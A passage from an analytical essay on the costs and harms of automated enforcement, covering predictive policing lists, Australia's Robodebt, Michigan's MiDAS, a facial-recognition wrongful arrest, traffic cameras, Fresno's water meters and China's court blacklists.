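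The team compared listed people with others who had similar records and risk scores but were not on the list. Listed people were just as likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide over the following year. They were 39 percent more likely to have some contact with the police and nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though that last figure is based on only nine arrests, against five in the matched group. Police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked for suspects on the list, which came from a formula that estimated who might be killed.

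Three of the 426 people the formula named died by homicide within a year, a rate of 0.7 percent. That is more than 200 times the rate for Chicagoans with no arrest record, so the formula did find people in danger. But it missed more than 99 percent of the city's 405 homicide victims.

The sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, made heavier use of a list. His office scored residents on their criminal records and other police contacts, and sent deputies to the homes of those with high scores. The *Tampa Bay Times* reported in 2020 that the program had included almost 1,000 people in five years, at least a tenth of them under 18, and that deputies had made more than 12,500 visits. They came at night, questioned relatives, and wrote tickets for overgrown grass and missing house numbers on mailboxes. A former deputy said the aim was to make people's lives miserable until they moved or sued. Some residents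 sued, and in December 2024 the sheriff's office paid $105,000 to settle and admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights.

Jackson had warned prosecutors against picking a person and then searching the law books for an offence. The department did much the same, using a score to pick the person and sending deputies to look for violations on the front lawn. Many of the neighbours probably had long grass too, but deputies did not visit them. The department had enough deputies to do this because it concentrated them on a small number of households.

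### Cheap forecasts and expensive officers

Forecasting accounted for little of the cost of the Shreveport trial. Officers worked 5,233 hours, which cost about $168,000, while analysts and administrators added between $8,000 and $25,000. If AI had made the analysis free, the same money would have bought only 5 to 15 percent more patrol time. Place forecasting mostly redirected enforcement, which fits the Los Angeles arrest figures. The number of officers there stayed the same, and arrests moved into the boxes without rising overall.

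Cameras could change that by making it cheaper to watch the places on the map. Keeping an officer in each of 20 boxes around the clock would take 480 hours a day, or $15,360 at Shreveport's average of $32 an hour. Having AI review the pictures from one camera in each box would cost about $17 a day at Patel's price, plus the cost of the cameras. Drones offer a similar saving for emergency calls, and some American departments already send one ahead of the patrol car. Officers would still have to go and stop the person, but only when the camera or drone showed something.

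If a city put cheap cameras only in the predicted boxes, the cameras would find far more offences there, and residents' reports would make up a smaller share of the data. Ensign and colleagues found that the distortion grows as a model relies more on crimes that the police discover themselves. Cameras on every street would remove the feedback loop, because no area would go unobserved, but the police would then be watching everybody.

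AI could also reduce the time officers spend on paperwork. Some police forces use it to draft reports from body-camera audio. In a 2024 randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, an early version of this software did not make officers write reports any faster, but better models may do so. The paperwork for a minor arrest gives an officer a reason to let someone off with a warning. Faster reports would weaken that reason and free up time for patrols.

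Britain is investing in both kinds of forecast. In August 2025 the government announced an initial £4 million to develop a map of England and Wales that is meant to predict where crime will happen by 2030. In April 2025 the Ministry of Justice had confirmed that it was researching ways to predict who might commit murder, and said the work was for research only. The government also plans to increase the number of vans with live facial recognition to 50. These vans compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, so police no longer have to visit each address to find them, which would have made Chicago's list much cheaper to act on. However, a false match can lead officers to stop the wrong person.

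*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used for surveillance or policing, including the British vans and Flock's number-plate cameras. It concludes from public documents and reporting that human oversight fails when the people operating a system ignore its rules. Sharing a system among many agencies adds a risk that each agency will treat the safeguards as someone else's responsibility.

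### The European ban

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk that someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to judge aspects of a person, such as their behaviour. The law's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that cannot justify such a prediction on their own. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

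The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. A department might defend a score by pointing to other evidence, and courts will have to decide how much evidence is enough. The ban covers assessments of a person's risk of committing an offence, so a list that predicts only who will become a victim falls outside its wording. Chicago's formula predicted victims, and the city's police used the results to look for suspects.

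Place forecasts such as PredPol's generally remain legal in the EU because they score squares on a map, not people. The law also does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for national security. And because it covers only AI, a sheriff who ranked residents using a fixed points system written by his staff could argue that his list was not an AI system.

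## Automated accusations and the burden of proof

A crime forecast only suggests where an officer might look, but some governments also use software at the analysis stage, to decide whether a particular person broke a rule. Much of the saving comes from making the accused do work that officials used to do. Postal tax audits already do this by requiring the taxpayer to send the proof. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government did the same in more than a million reviews of welfare payments, under a scheme Australians came to call Robodebt. The government had no legal basis for the debts it raised.

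### How Robodebt created debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earned in each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported pay to the tax office, often as one total for the year. The department had compared the two for years. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview by the public inquiry into the scheme, officers used to pick about 20,000 files a year with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to supply more exact pay records.

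Robodebt removed the officer from most cases. The inquiry's overview and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describe the process that replaced the officer's work:

1. The department obtained a person's yearly pay from the tax office.
2. Its software divided that pay evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
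3. The software compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, the department wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online.
5. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software calculated a debt from the average. The department could add a 10 percent penalty.
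6. The department collected the money by cutting current benefits, seizing tax refunds or using debt collectors.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

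| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

*Illustrative benefit rates, in Australian dollars, like all the Robodebt sums here.*

With the penalty, she would owe $6,435, although she and her employer had both reported her pay correctly. Logging on might not have helped, because if she correctly confirmed that she had earned $26,000 that year, the software would use her answer to raise the debt.

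Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly change. Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University analysed the government's data and found almost nobody with completely stable earnings, according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Many people also received benefits for only part of the year.

The department already had the tax data, and ordinary software did the division, so none of this needed AI. The process was cheap because the department dropped the inquiry that used to follow a mismatch.

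### Silence as proof

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the department had the legal power to demand the missing pay records itself, and argues that the scheme reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The department also deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online.

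Many people never responded. Some letters went to addresses that former recipients had left years before. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact, and the inquiry concluded that the other 60 percent of planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online system.

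Staff might have caught some of these mistakes, but a department whistleblower said officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence the person or employer had already provided (quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). The minister's office dismissed the claims as incorrect, though the department had found it necessary to introduce a manual check.

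### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

In November 2016 the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, boasted that the new system was starting 20,000 reviews a week, up from 20,000 a year (CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*). Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) add up to about 1.15 million reviews over the life of the scheme. At the old rate, those reviews would have taken officers about 57 years.

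The old cost of enforcement had therefore protected a great many people on benefits from demands for money they did not owe. This counts against the argument that high enforcement costs mainly sheltered the well-off. Because staff were limited, officers pursued only the strongest cases and left people with small or innocent discrepancies alone.

Neither the law nor the official watchdogs replaced that protection quickly. In 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the social security legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging, and it stated falsely that the way officials assessed income would not change. Parliament never voted on the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, cleared it in April 2017 after officials misled his office. About four-fifths of the reviews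 took place after the start of 2017, when newspapers were already reporting many wrong debts.

People who appealed often won, but that did not stop the scheme either. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) notes that the government kept using income averaging even though a tribunal had rejected it in numerous decisions. The government wrongly claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It stopped using the method in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process broke the law, and later refunded the money.

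The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, delivered its *Report* in July 2023. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and it knew of several people who had taken their own lives after receiving a debt. It did not propose to ban automated decisions, but its recommendations include a clear way to seek review, a plain explanation of how the process works, and publication of the rules so that independent experts can examine them.

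In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either of them for prosecution because their most important admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial.

The first Robodebt class action ended in 2021 with a settlement of about $112 million. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, which gave lawyers grounds to allege that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2026. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years,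 mostly through Robodebt. The scheme has instead cost it more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to decide that people had committed fraud, a more serious accusation than owing money. When a claim did not match an employer's records, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire and treated a missing or unsatisfactory answer as proof of deliberate fraud. Engstrom (2024) notes in *The Automated State* that people had only a few days to respond. MiDAS could also spread a person's quarterly pay evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt spread yearly pay over fortnights. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

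The agency accused roughly 40,000 people in about two years. State officials later reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided without human involvement and found that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong.

Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records does not show. To establish it, an investigator would have had to question the accused. The agency could skip this step, the most expensive part of the case, by treating a failure to respond as an admission.

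### The arrest of Angela Lipps

On 14 July 2025 officers arrested Angela Lipps while she was babysitting at her home in Tennessee. Prosecutors in North Dakota had charged her with bank fraud and theft in a state she says she had never visited. She was in jail in Tennessee until October and then in Fargo, North Dakota, until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. Vagle, a law professor, writes in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that Lipps had proof of being in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

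The police in Fargo were looking for a woman who had used a fake military identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars. Detectives from the separate police force in neighbouring West Fargo had a similar case, and ran the photograph from a fake card through their facial recognition software, which pointed to Lipps. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photographs. He pointed out that the person pictured on a fake card may not be the person who used it.

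Vagle calls the match a false positive. But by Zibolski's account, the software may have matched the photograph correctly, and the detectives drew the wrong conclusion from it, which more accurate software would not have prevented.

A Fargo detective checked the result by comparing the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). The comparison added very little evidence, because her face was the reason her name had come up. Suppose one woman in a million looks enough like the woman in a video to satisfy a detective. If a bank clerk had supplied the suspect's name, such a rare resemblance would be strong evidence. But about 170 women and girls in the United States would pass the same test, and a search through billions of photographs is a good way to find them.

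The useful checks had nothing to do with her face, such as finding out where she had been that day. Without face search, detectives needed this kind of work to get a name at all. After a cheap match, it is an extra expense, and its only likely result is losing the suspect. Vagle adds that people tend to trust an automated answer over other evidence, including their own senses. The cost of jail did not prompt police to check again either, since the first jail was in another state.

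West Fargo's detectives had the same lead but charged nobody because they did not have enough evidence. So the human check can still work when a department insists on it. Vagle cites an American Civil Liberties Union count of more than a dozen wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition matches. The count includes only known cases, and nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many searches police ran.

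In March 2026 Zibolski apologised for the damage to the community's trust, but he did not apologise to Lipps because the investigation was still open. He also banned his officers from using other departments' facial recognition. Lipps sued for $10 million in September (ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026)), and by early December the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss the case (Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026)).

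### Would better AI wrongly accuse fewer people?

Engstrom argues that for every horror story about government automation, there will be a success story in which software makes decisions more accurate and fairer. He thinks critics rely too heavily on MiDAS, which is more than a decade old. Robodebt was even cruder, since its central step was simple division. A current AI model could read payslips, notice that a job had ended in December, and draft a question to the employer. That would have cleared the woman in the example and restored much of the officer's inquiry at a fraction of the cost.

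This works well against errors caused by skipping the analysis, but it does less about officials who want the savings from skipping it. Robodebt's managers went ahead even though they had pilot results showing that most people would not respond.

Even a much more accurate system can wrongly accuse more people if it handles more cases. The number of wrongful accusations is the number of accusations multiplied by the share that are wrong. The table combines Robodebt's increase from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 a week with invented error rates, and assumes every review ends in an accusation.

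| | Accusations a year | Share wrong | Wrongly accused | Rightly accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Software, equally accurate | 1,040,000 | 20% | 208,000 | 832,000 |
| Software, a tenth of the errors | 1,040,000 | 2% | 20,800 | 1,019,200 |
| Software, 52 times fewer errors | 1,040,000 | 0.38% | 4,000 | 1,036,000 |

*Illustrative error rates.*

Software with a tenth of the officers' error rate would still wrongly accuse five times as many people as they did. Wrongful accusations would stay at 4,000 only if the error rate fell by the same factor as the number of cases rose.

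The share of wrong accusations is also likely to rise with volume, because officers start with the strongest cases and more of the people in the remaining cases are innocent. The inquiry thought the 20,000 files officers had reviewed each year had probably already yielded most of the money. Suppose an agency checks a million people, of whom 10,000 broke the rule, with software that catches 99 percent of the offenders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 9,900 offenders and 9,900 innocent people, so half the accusations would be wrong. Cutting the rate of false flags to 0.1 percent would reduce the number of innocent people flagged to 990. If the lower price then led the government to run ten such checks instead of one, the number would return to 9,900.

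The last column of the table also matters. If the offence hurts people, a million correct findings may be worth some thousands of mistaken ones, provided an accusation only starts an inquiry. Under Robodebt and MiDAS, the accusation became the verdict unless the person could overturn it. The same error rate does far more harm in that arrangement, at least until AI makes it as easy to answer an accusation as to make one.

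Automated mistakes can be easier to correct in bulk than an officer's. The Australian software made the same mistake in every case, so the government could identify and refund 381,000 people, and lawyers could sue on behalf of all of them at once. But it took more than four years to stop the scheme, and compensation is taking even longer. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who want their losses assessed individually should expect the first payments in mid-2028, thirteen years after the first letters went out.

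## Traffic cameras and near-total enforcement

Robodebt demanded money from people who had broken no rule, whereas traffic cameras usually record a real violation, such as a car crossing the line or exceeding the limit. Cameras also automate all three stages of enforcement, so they are a good example of what happens when a government fines nearly everyone who breaks a minor rule.

Camera enforcement is cheap partly because the ticket goes to the car's registered owner, so nobody has to establish who was driving. Virginia and California compensate for this with a milder penalty, a civil fine that normally adds no points to a licence. Sending tickets by post also saves money, although Askland notes in *Photo Radar on a Slippery Slope* (2013) that a few courts objected to citations sent by first-class mail.

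Most of the saving in enforcement costs comes from sensors and databases, and AI is extending it to more rules. *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety* (Cheng, Dong and Pang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of camera. Conventional cameras take a picture when an electromagnetic sensor triggers them, and detect only a few kinds of violation. Advanced cameras film constantly and use machine learning to detect many kinds. Programs that read number plates are often more than 97 percent accurate, but at 97 percent, a million readings would contain 30,000 errors if nobody checked them.

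### One speed limit, 52 programs

The figure of 500 tickets in an hour comes from an experiment by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti that later became a chapter of *Robot Law*. They took speed data from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute and added a file of speed limits. Fifty-two programmers, working separately, then wrote programs that counted the violations and issued mock tickets.

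According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks. Shay's team told one group to apply the letter of the law. Others worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

*Strict-ish liability*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, describes programmers who had the same speeds and limits but whose results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The results differed because the programmers had to decide how much speeding to tolerate and whether a long stretch of it was one offence or hundreds.

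Suppose a car in a 30 mph zone breaks the limit three times, going 33 mph for two minutes, 38 mph for one minute and 43 mph for thirty seconds. A sensor takes a reading every second.

| Rule in the program | Tickets | Fines at $50 each |
|---|---|---|
| One for every reading above the limit | 210 | $10,500 |
| One for each unbroken spell above the limit | 3 | $150 |
| One for each spell at 6 mph or more above it | 2 | $100 |
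| One for each spell at 11 mph or more above it | 1 | $50 |
| One for each spell at 16 mph or more above it | 0 | $0 |

*Illustrative figures.*

Chicago's speed cameras issue tickets starting at 6 mph over the limit, and California's start at 11. A speed limit does not define how long one offence lasts, so a programmer who writes a ticket for every second, as in the first row, is also making up a rule, even though this looks like the strictest reading of the law.

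The Prius also went over the speed limit on hills when the driver had set the cruise control to exactly that speed, so a strict program would have fined someone who was trying to obey. The prosecution does not normally have to prove that a driver meant to speed, and the Oxford post raises the question of whether legislators were willing to drop that protection partly because they expected the police to miss most offences.

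After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who said she would if she could add a secret exemption for herself (Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013)). The researchers warned governments against leaving such code to contractors, because someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide small details in it. They also wanted the code open to inspection.

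### The fork at Foshan

Accurate enforcement on a badly marked road caused a scandal in Foshan, a city next to Guangzhou in southern China. Police said electronic monitoring recorded 184,373 violations at a Y-shaped expressway fork between 18 March 2020 and 1 April 2021. Most were illegal lane changes, which usually carry a fine of 200 yuan (about $31) and three licence points, according to *Traffic police fix fork in Foshan freeway* (Zheng, 2021). If every driver paid, the fines came to about 37 million yuan. The police denied an online rumour that the cameras had caught 624,000 drivers and brought in 120 million yuan.

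Drivers complained that the fork had no dotted line where cars in the left lanes could lawfully move over, and no sign telling them to change lanes earlier. Someone filmed the spot with a drone and counted 27 violations in three minutes. At that rate, drivers would reach the police's daily average of about 485 in less than an hour. Either the drone caught an unusually bad moment or the cameras missed most of the violations, so enforcement may have been far from total even at this notorious site.

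The provincial government sent a task force, and within days the police had painted dotted lines, added an alternative lane and put up clear signs. An officer who had to pull over each car would probably have noticed on the first morning that everyone was making the same mistake, and would have had good reason to ask for better road markings. The cameras cost almost nothing to keep running and could bring in about 97,000 yuan a day, so nobody who ran them had to ask why so many people were breaking the rule.

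### China's rules for cameras

China had tightened its law on camera evidence before complaints about Foshan spread in April 2021. Article 41 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), revised that January, requires authorities to have monitoring devices reviewed legally and technically. The devices must be reasonably placed and clearly marked, and their locations must be made public. Authorities must check what a device records and cannot use unchecked records as evidence. They must also notify people promptly and make it easy to see the evidence and contest it.

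The duty to check records restores only a little of the work that the camera removed. If a reviewer took four minutes per case, roughly the pace of the officer in Modesto who checked tickets by hand, the Foshan site would need about 32 hours of work a day. Four people could do that, and the fines would cover their wages many times over.

Article 33 requires authorities to waive the penalty for a minor violation that a person corrects promptly and that does no harm. It also bars a penalty for anyone who can prove they were not at fault. As written, this is more lenient than an ordinary American speed limit, but a driver has to know about the provision, gather evidence and argue the case to avoid a 200-yuan fine, whereas a traffic officer could have let the driver go on the spot.

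In February 2024, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued guidelines on fines that covered the cameras (State Council, 2024). Local governments had to identify and remove enforcement devices that were unlawful, unauthorized or unnecessary, and report the results to their superiors (Mondaq's *A Plausible Administrative Effort to Constrain the Discretionary Power*). They had until the end of the year. They also had to report new devices, and unusually high income from fines could lead to an inspection, according to China Daily's *Rectifying arbitrary fines entails close oversight* (2024). That article explains that fines can easily escape budget supervision, which makes them attractive to local governments. It also repeats the 120 million yuan figure from Foshan as fact, three years after the police denied it.

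The guidelines did not quickly end the pursuit of revenue. In December 2024 Premier Li Qiang told officials to watch for "abnormal growth" in income from fines and confiscations, which had risen by double-digit percentages in some provinces that year, Chen reports in *China to Monitor Unusual Surge in Local Gov't Income From Fines, Confiscations*. That income includes money from courts, tax cases and market regulation, so it does not show how many cameras local governments removed or whether camera fines fell.

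### Fines as revenue

American camera programs also raise a lot of money. Virginia's speed cameras recorded 957,780 violations in 2025, and 607,899 of them were successfully prosecuted, according to state police figures reported by Carscoops. The penalties totaled $54.1 million, or about $89 per successful prosecution. The state had 228 cameras in school zones and nine in work zones. Those nine recorded almost a third of the violations, an average of about 33,500 each, compared with 2,900 for each school-zone camera.

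A company that earns a share of each ticket has a reason to want more speeding. California's pilot program for speed cameras in six cities tries to avoid this. San Francisco pays its contractor, Verra Mobility, $7.4 million over six years for 33 cameras, or about $103,000 a month, and the contract forbids any payment linked to the number of tickets (Fix, *California's speed cameras are here*). Lauren Fix, a columnist who suspects the cameras are a "money grab", estimates that the first month's fines came to between $600,000 and $1.2 million.

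The flat fee removes the company's incentive to issue more tickets, but the city still gains from each one, so state law limits how it can spend the money. Fines must first cover the cost of the program, and cities must spend the rest on road safety, such as speed bumps and better crossings, not on filling general budget gaps. Speed bumps should in turn reduce future fine revenue. Fines start at $50, for driving 11 to 15 mph over the limit, and reach $500 only above 100 mph. These amounts fit Becker's point that penalties can be small when detection is nearly certain.

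Chicago's cameras operate without such limits and have brought in more than $1.3 billion since 2003, according to ProPublica's *Chicago's Race-Neutral Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most*. In 2020 Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed issuing speeding tickets from 6 mph over the limit instead of 11, and the city council approved the change as part of the annual budget. Lightfoot's office cited a sharp rise in traffic deaths, but a group that supports cameras suspected that the purpose was revenue. Chicago used its budget to enforce speed limits more strictly without hiring officers or changing the limits, whereas Stigler had seen the enforcement budget as a way to soften a law that voters disliked.

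Rodney Perry, a 28-year-old who had just started a business, received eight speeding tickets in 2021, five of them for driving 6 or 7 mph over the limit. Three red-light tickets and late penalties brought his debt to more than $700, and the city clamped his car. A $100 ticket can grow to $244 if the driver pays late. Almost half of the tickets issued to low-income residents incur extra penalties, compared with 17 percent for upper-income residents, so the same violation often costs a poor driver more.

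### Do cameras prevent crashes?

Cheng and colleagues studied a Chinese city of about 13 million people that installed cameras at different junctions at different times in the mid-2010s. They used police records to compare accidents near junctions with advanced cameras to accidents near junctions with conventional cameras or none. Accidents near the advanced cameras fell by 8.3 percent on average and stayed lower. They found no sign that accidents moved to other junctions or that pedestrians bore more of the risk. They estimate that advanced cameras at every junction with traffic lights would have prevented 1,190 accidents a year, 379 of them with casualties. City officials chose where the cameras went, so the result depends on how well the researchers matched the junctions.

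New York City installed 2,000 speed cameras between 2014 and 2023 and issued 18 million tickets. Stagoff-Belfort and colleagues used the gradual rollout to estimate that collisions fell by 5 percent a month and injuries by 2.5 percent. Over seven months, that compounds to 30 percent fewer collisions and 16 percent fewer injuries. In Chicago, researchers at the University of Illinois found that speed cameras reduced the expected number of fatal and severe-injury crashes by 15 percent.

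The evidence for red-light cameras is weaker. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of a South Korean city where injury crashes rose by 53 percent after the cameras were installed, and another that found 16.5 percent more rear-end crashes, presumably because drivers braked harder. In Houston, red-light cameras changed the kinds of accidents without reducing the total.

Speed cameras very probably save lives, and the evidence for this is clearer than for the other systems described so far. Weak enforcement of speed limits also harmed people, some groups more than others. Black Chicagoans die in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents, so they have more to gain from slower traffic, but they also receive more of the fines.

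### Officers and cameras compared

In Chicago, cameras came much closer than police officers to treating drivers of different races equally. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) compared the racial makeup of each road's users with that of the people who got camera tickets or were stopped by police there. David Levinson, one of the researchers, gives the main figures in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* (2024).

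| | Share of drivers on the road | Share of camera tickets | Share of police stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black drivers, where they are half of drivers | 50% | about 54% | about 70% |
| White drivers, where they are half of drivers | 50% | about half | under 20% |

*Chicago figures from Levinson.*

On a road where half the drivers are Black, a Black driver was therefore about 1.2 times as likely as another driver to get a camera ticket and 2.3 times as likely to be stopped by the police. The camera figures are less certain because the researchers had to infer the driver's race from the neighbourhood to which the city mailed the ticket, whereas police reports state it, as UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains.

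Chicago's pattern does not hold in every city. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compared officers' speeding stops in ten American cities with how much and how fast people drove there. On average, police stopped more drivers for speeding in areas with more non-white residents, but this average disparity was barely statistically significant. The disparity was large in Mesa, Arizona, and reversed in Houston.

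ProPublica found that between 2015 and 2019, majority-Black ZIP codes received 38 percent of the camera tickets that went to Chicago residents, although they had 27 percent of the households. Households there received more than twice as many tickets as those in majority-white ZIP codes. These findings and those of the Chicago study can both be true, because Xu and colleagues asked whether a camera treats the drivers who pass it alike, while ProPublica counted how many tickets each area received. Chicago's cameras are spread roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods, but the roads in those neighbourhoods differ.

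In 2020 a camera on West 127th Street, a four-lane road beside a steel plant in a majority-Black area, issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 mph over the limit. A camera on a two-lane stretch of West Montrose Avenue, in a whiter and richer area, issued five. Both streets had a 30 mph limit, but Montrose Avenue has a pedestrian island and bright crossings that make drivers slow down. Replacing officers with cameras removes the officers' prejudice but not the effects of decades of road building. A city that collects $100 from each driver who speeds on a wide road has less reason to pay for narrowing it.

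Cameras reduce bias in police stops only if they replace some of the stops. In Chicago, traffic stops rose from under 200,000 in 2016 to more than 570,000 in 2023, with hundreds of cameras already operating. More than half of the 2023 stops were for number plates, registration or faulty equipment. Levinson suggests automating enforcement of those rules too, which would remove the main reason officers stop cars. Drivers would then be fined for a broken light or a lapsed registration as reliably as for dangerous speeding, and the fines for these minor offences would fall hardest on people who cannot afford repairs.

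### Fresno's water meters

The clearest experiment on near-total enforcement of a minor rule involved outdoor water use in Fresno, California. The city restricts when households can water outdoors, and smart meters can detect nearly every violation at almost no cost. Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Man vs. Machine*, randomly assigned households to automated enforcement or in-person inspections, and to different fine levels. Automation raised the share of households punished from 0.1 percent to 14 percent. Violations fell by 17 percent and summer water use by 3 percent, while higher fines made little difference. Complaints to the city rose by 1,102 percent.

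The city suspended the fines, weakened the rules, and then wrote new ones that effectively outlawed automated enforcement, according to the Cato Institute's *Man versus Machine*. It went back to sending out inspectors. Arizona had also abandoned its statewide speed cameras within a few years, though camera programs continued in fourteen of its cities.

Speed cameras offer more than water meters because they prevent injuries as well as waste. The programs that lasted also tolerate some mistakes. San Francisco sent only warnings for several months before issuing its first fines, and Chicago warns first-time speeders. Speeding fell by 72 percent at San Francisco's camera sites after the warnings and tickets began, even though drivers going less than 11 mph over the limit receive neither.

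## China's credit systems and automatic sanctions

Chicago sends workers to clamp the cars of drivers who don't pay their camera fines, but Chinese courts can put pressure on debtors without sending anyone out. They add the debtor's identity number to a list, and airlines and railways then refuse to sell that person plane or high-speed train tickets. The list is the best-developed part of what the Chinese government calls the social credit system.

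### No single score

Western coverage has often described social credit as a score that the government gives every citizen. Popular media companies likened it to an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which people treat each other according to their ratings (Szwajnoch 2025, *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance*).

China has no single national social credit score. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford summary of a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, describes four kinds of program. Courts and agencies keep blacklists of people and firms that have seriously broken the law. The central bank runs a register of loans and repayments, much like a credit bureau elsewhere. Technology companies rate their own customers. Finally, 19 of about 330 cities give residents points for good behaviour and deduct them for bad.

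Most of the work on China's social credit system concerns companies. According to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by the German research institute MERICS, the government keeps a file on each company with its permits, penalties, irregularities and any blacklist entries. These files do not produce a single score either.

Sesame Credit, a private product, added to the confusion. Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched it in 2015. It turned people's shopping habits into a three-digit score, with friends' scores making up 5 percent of the total. The central bank refused Sesame Credit an official credit licence in 2017, and it survives as a voluntary service with little purpose, according to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*.

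### From an unpaid debt to a refused ticket

The judgment-defaulter list is the Chinese courts' public blacklist of people and firms that have not complied with court rulings. China's top court, the Supreme People's Court, put it online in 2013. A listing works like this:

1. A court orders someone to pay a debt, and the person does not pay.
2. The creditor asks the court to enforce the ruling, and the court looks for money or property to seize.
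3. If the court decides that the debtor could pay but refuses to, it adds the debtor to the list. If the debtor is a company, the list also names its legal representative.
4. The court publishes the name and part of the identity number, and shares the list with other government bodies.
5. The debtor tries to buy a plane or high-speed rail ticket, which requires an identity number. The seller's computer finds the number on the list and refuses the sale.
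6. The restrictions last until the debtor settles the debt.

By 2019 the court had signed agreements with 60 government bodies to apply these and dozens of other restrictions, according to China Services Info's *Courts keeping tabs on those who remain in debt*. Chinese officials call this joint sanctions, meaning that a finding by one body brings penalties from many others. *Rule of Trust* (2018), a law review article, lists it as one of four mechanisms of social credit, along with gathering information, sharing it and labelling people.

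The refusal costs very little because the debtor comes to the railway, which needs the identity number anyway to issue a ticket. The China Story puts the list at about nine million citizens, a small table for any database. Having one agent follow each of them around the clock, at Bankston and Soltani's American rate of $50 an hour, would cost about $3.9 trillion a year.

Other bodies also bear most of the cost. The court decides once, and the railway and airlines then run the checks and lose the fares of the people they refuse. Refusing a service can punish someone severely at no cost to the court, so the restraint Friedman saw in expensive punishments disappears.

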